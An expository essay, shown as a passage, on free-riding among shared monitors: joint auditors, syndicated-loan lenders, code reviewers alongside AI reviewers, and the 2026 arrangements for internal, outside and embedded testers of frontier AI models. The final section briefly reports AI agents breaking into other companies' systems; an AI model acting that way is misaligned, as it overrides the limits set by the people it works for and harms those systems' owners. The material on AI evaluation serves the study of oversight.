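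Managers also respond to the liability rule. In a 1999 model by Hillegeist, which Ewert summarises, a change from proportionate to joint and several liability makes the auditor work harder but doesn't directly affect a manager who will be bankrupt if sued. Investors then trust the accounts more, so the share price reacts more strongly to reported profits. That makes an undetected lie more valuable to the manager, who lies more often. The accounts can end up less accurate even though the auditor checks more.

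*The Manager and the Auditor in a Double Moral Hazard Setting* (Feess and Nell, 1998) treats the manager and the auditor as a team with the problem Holmstrom described, and shows that a fee for finding mistakes can solve it. If an efficient auditor would miss 30 percent of false statements, and a missed one causes a loss of 100, the manager should bear 30 of that loss and the auditor 70. The manager should also pay the auditor 30 for each false statement it finds. The auditor then gains 100 by finding one, because it earns 30 and avoids paying 70. The manager pays 30 for a false statement whether or not the auditor finds it, which equals the expected harm. Professional codes forbid such fees, and an auditor who earned them might also dispute correct figures.

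Insurance can also weaken a monitor's incentive to take care. If an insurer covers 80 of a loss of 100, a lone monitor has only 20 at stake and chooses a level of care of 0.1 rather than 0.5. Ewert describes policies that avoid this by paying only if the auditor took due care, but the insurer must then be able to find out how careful the auditor was.

### The American reform of 1995

Large accounting firms in the United States had called ending joint and several liability one of the country's most urgent legal reforms. Congress largely granted their request in December 1995 with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. According to a summary in The CFO, a business publication, the act introduced proportionate liability for defendants in non-fraud cases and applies only to claims under the securities laws. If one defendant cannot pay, larger investors lose some of their damages, while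 small investors have more protection.

The reform therefore lies between the two pure rules. In the example with a penniless partner, suppose small investors suffered a fifth of the loss and can collect all of their share from the solvent monitor, while the other investors can collect only half of theirs. The monitor is then liable for 60, rather than the 50 or 100 it would owe under the pure rules, and chooses 0.3.

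Ewert reviews two studies that suggest audit quality fell after 1995. Lee and Mande (2003) found that profit-raising abnormal accruals at clients of the six biggest audit firms were larger in the three years after the act than in the three years before it. Geiger and colleagues (2006) examined almost 700 companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 2001. After the act, the biggest audit firms were less likely to have warned that these companies might fail, while smaller audit firms showed no apparent change. This contrast is the strongest evidence, because the biggest firms had the most money to lose under the old rule.

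It is still unclear whether the new liability rule caused the decline. The act also made securities lawsuits harder to bring, which would have weakened the threat to auditors even if the division of damages had stayed the same. Many American companies grew rapidly in the late 1990s, and accruals models work poorly for fast-growing companies. If the biggest audit firms had more of these companies as clients, their clients' accruals could have risen more for that reason. Bankruptcies after 1995 may also have been harder to predict than earlier ones.

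Research on share prices has not settled whether investors gained. Two studies found that prices rose on news of the act and a third found that they fell, largely because the researchers disagreed about which dates to examine. None of this research compares single audits with joint audits, so it is evidence about how auditors respond to lower liability, not about free-riding between two auditors.

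### Europe, France and India

In 2006, according to Ewert, Spain was the only member state of the European Union with proportionate liability for auditors. Austria, Belgium, Germany, Greece and Slovenia capped auditors' liability. In October 2005, six big audit networks faced 69 actual or likely claims in the EU of at least $10 million each, 16 of them above $200 million, though the eventual payments may have been much smaller.

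*Commission Recommendation of 5 June 2008* (European Commission, 2008) urged member states to limit the liability of auditors of listed companies. It argued mainly that insurance was becoming harder to obtain and that unlimited joint and several liability could deter new firms from auditing such companies. Member states could choose a cap, proportionate liability, or a limit agreed between the company and its auditor. Shareholders had to approve an agreed limit, the company had to publish it in the notes to its accounts, and courts had to be able to review it. The limits should not protect auditors who intentionally broke their duties.

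The recommendation was not binding, and it did not reconcile proportionate liability with its own principle that no limit should prevent injured parties from being "fairly compensated". Under proportionate liability, an investor goes without part of the damages if the other defendants are bankrupt. The recommendation also included little about how limits would affect auditors' effort, beyond a request that governments consider audit quality. London Economics had looked for an effect on effort in the accounts of 2,107 companies in 17 member states. It found no reliable difference in the quality of accruals between countries with and without caps, but accruals are too weak a measure to rule out an effect.

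France had no liability cap in 2006 and kept joint and several liability, so a joint auditor might have to pay for an error in the part its partner tested. Where liability depends on negligence, a firm that skipped the cross-review has itself been careless and cannot put all the blame on its partner. The incentive to do the cross-review would be weaker if civil courts reasoned as the regulator did in the Marionnaud case, where it excused the small firm for lack of ability. The large firm would then bear the damages alone, so it would have a strong reason to check everything, while the small firm would have little reason to check.

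In India, *SA 299 (Revised) Joint Audit of Financial Statements* (2018), a standard from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), makes each joint auditor responsible only for the work allocated to it. But the auditors are jointly and severally responsible for work they do not divide, for their shared planning decisions, and for checking that the accounts and the audit report comply with the law. They must all sign a document that records who does what. Unlike the French rule, the standard lets each firm assume that the others have done their part properly, without reviewing their work.

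Dividing the work in this way removes the free-rider problem, because neither firm can rely on the other, but it also means that neither can catch what the other misses. Suppose that a fault would cause a loss of 100 if missed and is equally likely to be in either half of the accounts, and that each firm checks one half, which costs half as much as checking everything. Each firm then minimises 50(1 − *p*) + 50*p*² and chooses *p* = 0.5. Together they find 50 percent of faults at a cost of 25, the same as the single monitor in the original example.

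The result depends on the firms dividing the work fairly and completely. ICAI's *Exposure Draft Standard on Auditing (SA) 299 (Revised) Joint Audits* (2017) called for a more or less equal split, encouraged firms to rotate their areas, and told them to leave no area unallocated. The final standard omits all three provisions, but it requires a firm that notices something relevant to another's area to report it in writing before the audit ends. Once the firms agree on how to treat such a matter, they are all responsible for it, so a firm with a doubt about its own area can share the risk by raising the doubt. A firm that disagrees with the others must issue a separate report.

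## Lenders who share a loan and the job of watching the borrower

A lender's loss is easier to measure than an auditor's, because it is money the lender has put into the loan. An auditor's loss from missing an error depends on courts and reputation. In a syndicated loan, several lenders fund one borrower under a common agreement. A bank called the lead arranger negotiates the terms, brings in the other lenders and usually deals with the borrower afterwards.

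Lenders monitor a borrower by reading its accounts, visiting its sites and having its collateral valued. Suppose ten banks each lend a furniture maker €10 million. A site visit costs €300,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a problem early enough to save €20 million. The visit is worth €2 million to the banks together, but only €200,000 to the bank that pays for it. That is less than the visit costs, so no bank will make it, even though each would benefit if another bank did.

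### Two lenders and a borrower who can hide profit

Khalil, Martimort and Parigi (2005), in *Monitoring a Common Agent*, modelled two financiers who each provide half the money for an entrepreneur's project. Only the entrepreneur sees the profit, θ, and he can keep whatever the financiers fail to extract. Financier *k* monitors him with an effort *p*ₖ between 0 and 1, at a cost *C*(*p*ₖ). Together they verify and recover a fraction of the profit,

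*q* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂,

and split it equally. This is the same formula as the chance that at least one of two independent monitors finds a fault.

The entrepreneur also makes a payment *t*ₖ to each financier, who ends up with *t*ₖ + *q*θ/2 − *C*(*p*ₖ). The contracts let the entrepreneur choose between paying more and being monitored little, or paying less and being monitored a lot. If he pretends to have had a bad year, he is monitored more closely.

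As a benchmark, suppose the two financiers merge. By monitoring more closely when the entrepreneur reports a profit of θ, they make it less attractive to report θ after earning more, and can collect larger payments when profits are high. The value of this is *h* = (1 − *F*)/*f*, where *F* is the probability of a profit of θ or less and *f* is the probability density at θ. The merged financiers monitor until

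*C*′(*p*) = (1 − *p*)*h*.

The factor 1 − *p* is there because some of the extra monitoring repeats what the other monitor has already done.

Next, suppose the financiers write separate contracts but can verify each other's monitoring and share its cost. The condition becomes

*C*′(*p*) = 2(1 − *p*)*h*,

so they monitor more than if they had merged. When financier 1 gets the entrepreneur to accept more monitoring, he also pays less to financier 2, whose contract offers him the same kind of choice. This drop exactly cancels financier 2's half of the additional profit recovered. Financier 2 gains nothing but still pays half the cost of the extra monitoring, while financier 1 gets the whole benefit at half price. Both financiers do this to each other, and both end up worse off.

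If neither can verify the other's monitoring, each contract can depend only on that financier's own effort. Let *r* be the increase in financier 2's monitoring when financier 1 monitors one unit more. Verification makes *r* equal to 1. Without it, *r* is between 0 and 1, and as long as the financiers monitor at all,

*C*′(*p*) = (1 − *p*)[(1 + *r*)*h* − (1 − *r*)θ/2].

A lower *r* weakens the incentive to monitor in two ways. Extra effort by financier 1 now brings less extra effort from financier 2, which shrinks the first term. The entrepreneur's payment to financier 2 also falls by less, so the drop no longer cancels financier 2's half of the recovered profit. Part of the benefit of financier 1's effort therefore goes to financier 2, which is the second term. This loss to financier 1 grows with profit, and above some profit level both financiers stop monitoring and accept a fixed payment,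 as in an ordinary loan. In the other two cases, the payments keep rising with profit, like dividends.

In the paper's numerical example, *C*(*p*) = *p*²/2 and *h* is always one half. In the table, the lowest possible profit is set close to zero, which makes the average profit 0.5.

| Arrangement | Effort of each | Profit recovered by monitoring | Monitoring cost plus profit the entrepreneur keeps |
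|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0.33 | 56% | 0.33 |
| Separate contracts, effort verified | 0.50 | 75% | 0.38 |
| Separate contracts, effort not verified | 0.25 | 43% | 0.36 |

The last row shows effort and recovery for a project with average profit, in the equilibrium with the least monitoring. Many other equilibria exist, because each financier's effort depends on how strongly it expects the other to respond. In every equilibrium, the financiers monitor the most profitable projects less than they would if they merged.

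Less monitoring is not necessarily bad in this model. The size of the profit is fixed, so monitoring affects only who gets it, and any money spent on monitoring leaves the three parties with less in total. By contrast, an undetected accounting error does harm of its own. The excessive monitoring in the verified case also depends on the entrepreneur's separate payments, which have no counterpart in a joint audit, so it doesn't follow that auditors who review each other's files will check too much.

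### Giving one bank the job

Syndicates usually make the lead arranger responsible for monitoring. According to Khalil and colleagues, having a lead bank also prevents individual lenders from making private deals with the borrower, which cause the excessive monitoring in their model. But the lead pays for the monitoring and receives only its own share of the benefit. The traditional solution is for the lead to keep a large part of the loan.

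The earlier example of a fault worth 100 shows when this helps. Suppose that, besides the usual 100*p*², a bank has to spend 1 on learning the borrower's business before it can check anything. A bank that would bear *S* of the loss chooses *p* = *S*/200, which saves it *S*²/400 before the fixed cost, so it monitors only if *S* is at least 20. Ten banks that bear 10 each therefore do not monitor, while a lead that bears 50 finds a quarter of the faults. Without the fixed cost, the ten banks would together find about 31 percent, more than the lead. The case for a single monitor here therefore depends on the fixed cost.

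Sufi (2007), in *Information Asymmetry and Financing Arrangements*, found that lead arrangers held larger shares of a loan when outsiders could learn little about the borrower. This fits the theory that the share gives the lead a reason to monitor, since such borrowers need more monitoring. It also fits the theory that a bank that knows a loan is good keeps a large share to convince the other lenders that it is good. The study measured shares at the time of the loan and did not observe what the banks did afterwards.

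Even so, researchers know more about incentives in loan syndicates than in joint audits, because a syndicate has an identified lead lender whose stake is a percentage of the loan. In joint audits, they mostly have to rely on each firm's share of the fee.

### What the monitoring records show

Gustafson, Ivanov and Meisenzahl (2021), in *Bank monitoring*, measured the effort banks put into monitoring syndicated loans. Banks typically asked for information at least monthly, and about 20 percent of loans involved active monitoring, meaning site visits or appraisals by outsiders. Monitoring increased with the lead bank's incentives and with the value of the information. This supports the retained-share theory more directly than Sufi's result does, because it links incentives to effort. The link is still an association, since a bank might both keep more of a loan and watch it more closely because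 the borrower needs watching.

In *Debt flexibility*, Bidder, Crouzet and colleagues (2025) found that lenders monitored shared (syndicated) loans more than single-lender loans, the opposite of what one might expect if free-riding were severe. They used regulatory data on 391,000 loans by large American banks from 2012 to 2023. Borrowers with syndicated loans had more frequent audits and updated their financial information more often. Lenders also changed the interest rate or maturity of 56 percent of syndicated loans at least once, compared with 37 percent of single-lender loans.

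Bidder and colleagues attribute about half of the gap in loan changes to economies of scale. The median syndicated loan was about nine times as large as the median single-lender loan, and a fixed cost is easier to justify on a larger loan. Loans with more creditors had only slightly fewer changes. Free-riding may still make lenders monitor less than a single lender would on a loan of the same size, but it doesn't eliminate monitoring.

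Lenders also respond to checks by outsiders. US federal examiners review a selection of syndicated loans, and *The Impact of Bank Supervision on Corporate Credit* (Ivanov and Wang, 2019) used the assignment of loans to these reviews to study the effect of closer supervision. It found that lead banks monitored more, rather than leaving the work to the examiner as a free-rider would. Unlike a fellow lender, however, an examiner judges the bank as well as the borrower, so neglecting a loan is riskier for the bank when an examiner is about to review it.

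### Arrangers that sell their share

The retained-share theory assumes that the lead keeps its share. In *Do Lead Arrangers Retain Their Lead Shares?* (2020, revised January 2026), Blickle, Fleckenstein and colleagues checked this for 71,007 loans made between 1993 and 2018. Earlier work mostly used Dealscan, a commercial database that records some lenders' shares when a loan is made. Blickle and colleagues used a registry kept by US bank supervisors, which tracks each loan's ownership over time.

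How much of a loan banks keep depends on its type. They mostly keep credit lines, which let a company borrow up to a limit when it needs to, and term loans that the borrower repays in instalments. They arrange other term loans mainly for institutional investors, such as loan funds. For tax and practical reasons, these investors seldom join the original syndicate and instead agree to buy their shares from the banks a few days later. The average institutional loan has 5 lenders at origination and about 180 within ten days. The lead lender's average share is 47 percent in Dealscan, but in the registry it is 13 percent within ten days and 6 percent within the first year.

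Blickle and colleagues count a loan as sold if the lead's share falls below 0.5 percent.

| Type of loan | Sold by the first registry report | Same, weighted by volume |
|---|---|---|
| Credit lines | 3% | 3% |
| Term loans held mainly by banks | 12% | 18% |
| Institutional term loans | 48% | 53% |

Over the life of the loan, leads sold their share in 61 percent of institutional loans. Across all loan types, such sales covered less than 3 percent of outstanding loan volume in 1995 and around 40 percent in the last years of the data. A lead's share at origination is therefore a much better guide to its incentives in older loans than in recent institutional ones. In the worked example, a lead whose share of the loss fell from 47 to 13 would stop monitoring.

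The lead may still have money at risk through the borrower's other loans. About half of term loans come with a credit line, which the lead usually keeps. But for 28 percent of institutional loans, everything the lead had lent or promised the borrower fell at some point below 2 percent of the amount it had arranged. A credit line also gives the lead less incentive to watch the borrower than a term loan of the same size. After a default, lenders have typically recovered 95 percent of credit lines and 80 percent of term loans, so the loss on a credit line is a quarter as large even if the line is fully drawn, and many lines are undrawn.

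Sold loans did not go bad more often than retained ones, although they should have if the lead's share were the main thing that kept it careful. About 2.4 percent of loans in the main comparison later missed payments, and the risk was 1.5 percentage points lower for sold loans than for retained loans with similar interest rates and other characteristics. Other comparisons gave smaller gaps, but sold loans did not do worse in any of them. Investors also did not pay less for loans whose arranger had sold its share.

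By contrast, one result is weak evidence that a smaller stake does harm. Examiners were about two percentage points more likely to give a loan a poor rating when the lead's total exposure to the borrower was between 2 and 5 percent than when it was above 10 percent. But this difference appeared in only two of six comparisons, and loans with exposure below 2 percent showed no such problem.

### Why sold loans do no worse

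Arrangers may find it easier to sell good loans. An arranger often guarantees the borrower a maximum interest rate before finding investors, which takes about 45 days. If bad news arrives in the meantime, investors may refuse to buy the loan at that rate, leaving the arranger holding it. Blickle and colleagues found that when the price of the borrower's other loans fell by 1 percent, the arranger was about one percentage point less likely to sell its share. The gap in performance between sold and retained loans also widened after such news.

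This kind of selection could hide a decline in monitoring. Suppose 3.5 percent of the loans that arrangers can't sell go bad. Among the loans they can sell, 2 percent would go bad with careful monitoring and 2.5 percent without it. The sold loans would then default less often than the unsold ones even if nobody monitored them. Default rates therefore can't show whether arrangers monitor less after a sale. Finding out requires records of effort like those that Gustafson and colleagues used.

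The risk of being stuck with a bad loan also gives the arranger a reason to check the borrower before lending. Blickle and colleagues estimate that a typical large arranger would lose about $60 million if careless screening raised the default rate on its institutional loans by 10 percentage points. On the same assumptions, all the lenders together would lose about $720 million, so the arranger would bear roughly a twelfth of the loss. But this incentive ends once the arranger sells the loan, and institutional loans have an average term of almost six years.

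An arranger's reputation can give it a reason to keep monitoring. Arrangers that had 10 percentage points more loans go bad had a market share 0.76 points lower in the same year, against an average of 2.7 percent. At typical fees of 2 to 3 percent of loan volume, an arranger would lose about $50 to $75 million in fees. Adding the $60 million, it would bear between 15 and 19 percent of the lenders' loss, as if it had permanently kept that share of the loans. This is more than the 6 percent that lead arrangers hold on average within the first year, though it counts the whole fall in market share as punishment by investors. Blickle and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what monitoring costs the banks, so it is hard to say whether these incentives are strong enough.

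Other studies support the idea that reputation and retained shares can substitute for each other. Lin and Paravisini (2011), in *What's Bank Reputation Worth?*, studied banks whose reputation suffered when one of their borrowers was found to have committed fraud. These banks then funded a larger share of the loans they monitored, apparently because other lenders no longer trusted them on reputation alone. The total supply of credit still fell, so the larger stake only partly made up for the damaged reputation.

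A bank may also earn money from the borrower in other ways. Neuhann and Saidi (2016), in *Does Bank Scope Improve Monitoring Incentives in Syndicated Lending?*, argue that a bank that sells a company many services has reason to monitor it even if it holds a small share of the loan. They found support for this in the repeal of the Glass-Steagall Act, a US law that had kept commercial and investment banking apart. Jiang, Kundu and Xu (2023), in *Monitoring with Small Stakes*, add that lenders can profit from renegotiating a loan and that knowing the borrower's condition helps them do so. After a tax change made renegotiation easier, banks took smaller shares of new loans and monitored more diligently. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of this research, lenders with smaller stakes asked for field examinations more often than a comparison group with larger stakes.

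These results weaken the claim that a lead must keep a large share of the loan, but not the claim that it needs something to lose. The 2022 version of the study by Blickle and colleagues, *The Myth of the Lead Arranger's Share*, presented the sales as a challenge to the theory. The 2026 version more cautiously accepts that retained credit lines may give the lead some of the incentive to monitor that the theory attributed to its share.

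Private debt funds, which have increasingly replaced banks as lenders to small, risky companies, may work differently. Jang's preliminary research in *Distressed Debt Renegotiation* suggests that these funds also watch for trouble through covenants, which are promises in the loan contract such as a limit on debt. The research is about how the funds renegotiate with troubled borrowers and does not measure how much they check on them.

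The best evidence on free-riding would compare how often lenders inspect similar borrowers when they lend alone and when they share the loan. *Bank Monitoring with On‐Site Inspections* (2026) provides half of this comparison, with inspection records for construction loans that were not syndicated. Banks inspected more when the local economy or their own finances weakened, and after a negative report they refused more of the borrower's requests for money. Similar records for shared construction loans, listing which bank ordered each inspection, would show how much the other lenders leave to the lead bank and whether it inspects more to compensate.

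## Software code review with several reviewers

Software projects keep the kind of records that joint audits and shared loans lack. Before a change to a program takes effect, other programmers usually read it. The review software logs who they were, what they wrote and how long they took, and developers can often trace later defects to the part of the program that caused them.

### How a change gets approved

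Suppose a programmer changes how an online shop calculates sales tax. She uploads the change to Gerrit, a common review tool. She then invites reviewers, lets the software pick people who know that part of the program, or announces the change on a mailing list so that anyone can take it. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and she replies or uploads a new version. Each reviewer then gives a score for whether they agree with the change and how confident they are. A colleague or an automated program also tests that the change works. Once the change has the approvals the team requires, for example one from a reviewer and one from a tester, Gerrit adds it to the shared program.

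If a change needs only one approval, each invited reviewer has a reason to wait for another to read it. Reviewers rarely pay damages for errors they miss, but they may have to help fix them, and colleagues can look up who approved the change.

### One, two or four reviewers

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly varied the number of reviewers on a commercial project at Lucent Technologies, where programmers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. The study covered 88 inspections over 18 months. For each one, the researchers drew teams of one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some code went to two separate teams. The reviewers first read the code alone and noted suspected defects, then met to decide which were real.

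Single reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines of code than teams of two. Teams of four found no more than teams of two, although they used significantly more working hours. The result for single reviewers comes from only seven inspections, because Porter and colleagues stopped using single reviewers early when they performed poorly. Teams generally found more defects in the first months of the project than later, so this early timing should have helped the single reviewers.

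Reviewers in teams of four found about as many defects on their own as reviewers in teams of two, whereas free-riding would have made them find fewer. They seldom found the same defects, so four reviewers should have brought about twice as many to the meeting as two. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams may have dismissed real defects at their meetings, since teams of four rejected a larger share of the issues that reviewers raised. This is probably only part of the explanation, because teams of four would have had to reject at least half of what reviewers brought to cancel out the doubling, and the average for all inspections was 26 percent.

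Another result is harder to explain that way. Two separate teams of two found no more defects than one team of four, even though their meetings were smaller. They also found no more than a single team of two, although the two teams' findings hardly overlapped. Each team may have been free-riding, reading less carefully because another was inspecting the same code. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only 19 such inspections and the number of defects varied widely. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), reported that much of the variation remained unexplained, so something other than team size and the number of sessions must have had a large effect.

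### Naming one reviewer

Programmers at Meta often send a change to a whole team instead of to one person. Each member may assume that somebody else will review it. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act, or act later, when a task falls to a group. To test a remedy, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues randomly divided 12,500 programmers into two groups (*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, 2023). When someone in the first group sent a change only to a team, the software also named one reviewer, chosen at random from the three it ranked as most suitable. In the second group, such changes went to the team alone.

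Naming a reviewer cut the time that changes spent waiting for review or under review by 11.6 percent. Reviewers looked at each change on screen for about as long as before, so they do not seem to have rushed. One programmer feared that the named reviewers would neglect other work, but the researchers found no significant delay for changes that already had a named reviewer. The trial is good evidence that naming a reviewer speeds up review, but it did not count defects, so it leaves open whether named reviewers catch more defects.

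### Discussion, numbers and later defects

Researchers have compared code reviews with later defects in projects that did not assign reviewers at random. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied four releases from three open-source programs, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component (a folder of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They controlled for other likely causes of defects, such as the component's size, its earlier defects and how many people had made only a few changes to it.

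Components in which developers had reviewed a larger share of the changes tended to have fewer later defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In one release of Qt, 254 components had later defects, even though developers had reviewed every change in 222 of them.

McIntosh and colleagues then looked only at fully reviewed components, which left three releases with enough data. They measured how many changes were approved only by their own author, how many were reviewed at more than 200 lines an hour, and how many received no comments from anyone but the author. Components with more undiscussed changes later had more defects in all three releases. Self-approval and hasty review each had a significant effect in only one release. In one release of Qt, the model predicted five additional defects in a typical component where authors alone had approved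 at least 84 percent of the changes. This is a worst-case figure because the researchers rounded up every fraction of a defect.

These measures show whether anyone engaged with a change, not how many people did. They also can't distinguish a free-rider who approves without reading from a careful reviewer who finds nothing to criticise. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) similarly notes that people may inspect a change without leaving a comment. In a later version of the Qt study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues found that reviewers' expertise was also linked to quality.

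Records from three large Microsoft products, Bing, Office and SQL Server, show that authors typically invited three or four reviewers, and two took part. When more took part, the number of comments rose only slightly, and authors did not revise their changes more often. The additional reviewers may have been relying on the first two, or the first two may already have raised most of the problems.

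Such comparisons are difficult mainly because risky changes attract more reviewers. At Microsoft, authors and reviewers sometimes brought in more people because a change looked dangerous. Suppose 100 risky changes contain 40 defects and 100 routine ones contain 10. Three reviewers read each risky change and catch half the defects, which leaves 20. One reviewer reads each routine change and catches 30 percent, which leaves 7. The changes with three reviewers then have nearly three times as many later defects, even though their reviewers caught a larger share. Counting comments instead biases the comparison in favour of large groups, because a risky change gives people more to discuss. The small rise in comments at Microsoft may therefore overstate what the additional reviewers contributed.

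### Diffusion of responsibility, free-riding and overload

A group may review code badly for at least three reasons. The first is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could, even when acting would take very little effort. The second is free-riding, in which a reviewer calculates that their own effort isn't worthwhile because others are also reviewing. The third is overload, in which a reviewer has too much to do and would be just as slow or careless reviewing alone.

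The trial at Meta is evidence that overload isn't the whole explanation, because naming a reviewer sped up reviews without reducing the total amount of work. It doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because a named reviewer may feel more responsible but is also easier to blame for a delay, which would motivate even a purely calculating reviewer. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary what reviewers stand to lose from a missed defect, which none of these studies did.

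Rigby and colleagues tested overload more directly in another trial with 28,000 programmers, in which the software favoured less busy reviewers. The top-listed reviewer's workload fell by about 18 percent, but reviews took as long as before. This is a weak test because authors often chose someone who knew the code better over the less busy person. A similar system at Microsoft had shortened reviews by 14 to 21 percent, so overload probably does slow reviews in some places.

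Open-source projects provide evidence against a strong effect of group size. Rigby and Storey (2011), in *Understanding Broadcast Based Peer Review in Open Source Software Projects*, studied projects that send changes to thousands of people without assigning a reviewer. They found that this system works very well, whereas hardly anyone would respond if responsibility simply shrank as the group grew. Developers look for changes they are competent to review, and choosing their own work may give them a reason to act that an employee on a team's mailing list lacks. However, open-source projects also ignore many contributions.

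A slow response and a missed defect are separate problems. A change may sit untouched while everyone waits for someone else and then get a thorough review, or it may be approved within minutes because each reviewer trusts the others to have read it. In the Lucent experiment, single reviewers found fewer defects than pairs but took about as many days. At Meta, naming a reviewer saved time without changing how long people looked at the code. The evidence that groups respond slowly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their members read less carefully.

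### When an AI system comments first

Many projects now have an AI system review each change as well. A person who sees its comments could rely on them and inspect the code less. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers, who did 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. The developers worked without help in a third of the reviews and started from a review by GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time, in another third. In the rest, they started from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI.

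| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review they received | – | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted problems in their final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines they commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

If the developers had searched as well as they did unaided, and GPT-4's misses had been independent of theirs, together they would have found about 71 percent of the planted problems. They found only 50 percent. Overlap could explain the whole gap if GPT-4 listed only problems that people would have noticed anyway. But the developers also concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had flagged, and found few planted problems beyond those it had listed. They saved no time, so GPT-4 seems to have redirected their attention rather than reduced their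 effort. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI's review only after they have finished their own.

They also warn that the experiment may have been too small to detect some effects. GPT-4 was much weaker than the AI reviewers of 2026, so the complete review is a better guide to the effects of strong tools. Developers who received it still took the time to check its comments, but they knew researchers were recording them.

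None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed below randomly varied whether reviewers saw an AI's comments, so none measures whether seeing them leads people to inspect the same code less. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) comes closest. It examines an AI reviewer that the code-hosting site GitHub introduced in February 2025, and its subjects are maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. It compares 689 maintainers before and after they started using the AI reviewer, with 1,902 who did not use it as the control group. Adopters went on to handle about 10 percent more changes, with 14 percent more review comments on each.

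This looks like more scrutiny, but the count may include the AI's own comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that machine comments make human effort look greater than it is unless researchers separate them from human comments. Xu and colleagues also did not measure missed defects, and maintainers may have adopted the tool because they expected more work.

AI reviewers also don't seem to relieve overload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than those who did not. This may be because overloaded developers are more likely to turn to AI.

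Other studies find that human scrutiny is declining, but they mostly concern AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of such code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22 percent less effort into comments on individual lines. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The reviewers may have become careless or learned which AI-written changes they could trust. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines also fell in open-source AI projects, even on changes with no sign of AI authorship. The cause could be AI reviewers, heavier workloads or a change in which projects were active.

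The largest shift took place at a company that had told its programmers to double their output. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The remaining human reviews also became thinner. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of relying on the AI from that of having more code to read. The company also began approving some changes automatically, so part of the decline came from its own policy rather than from free-riding by reviewers. Changes that no person reads have only the AI as a reviewer, so no one catches what it misses.

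## Who tests AI models in 2026 and who answers for the result

Before a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases an AI model, up to three kinds of monitor test it: the company's own staff, outside evaluators and government testers. The company then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. French rules set out how joint auditors divide their work, review it and report on it, but AI testing has no single set of such rules. Each monitor works under its own contract, pledge or statute. Many of the current terms date from autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

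### The developer's own tests

A developer can test its model throughout training and internal use, with access to everything. It pays for these tests, sets most of their scope and chooses what to publish, though the law sets a minimum. The results usually appear in a long safety report known as a system card. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European rules, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems.

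The developer also has the strongest reason to want a good result, since a finding of danger can delay its product. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

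### Outside evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model in the weeks before its release. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's terms for such testing. Testers receive early versions of a model, sometimes without its safeguards. OpenAI offers all of them payment that doesn't depend on the result, though some decline it. They need OpenAI's written approval to publish, and under their contracts, whatever they discover with an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information.

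Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside tests of a finished model come too late, because a model can do harm while staff use it inside the company, long before release. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models, which an outsider with access only to the finished model cannot examine. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company. Even so, a test of the final version cannot catch problems that arose months earlier.

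Anthropic and OpenAI both began embedding evaluators in late 2026, on different terms. The table compares two of these arrangements with OpenAI's ordinary contracts for testing before release.

| | OpenAI's pre-release testers | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early versions of a model | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff have | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records |
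| Time | Before release | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
| Funding | OpenAI offers payment | Donations, no money from AI companies | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | Needs OpenAI's approval | Anthropic has no veto but can redact | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI, has the widest access. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact. METR may say publicly whether it thinks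 a redaction was justified.

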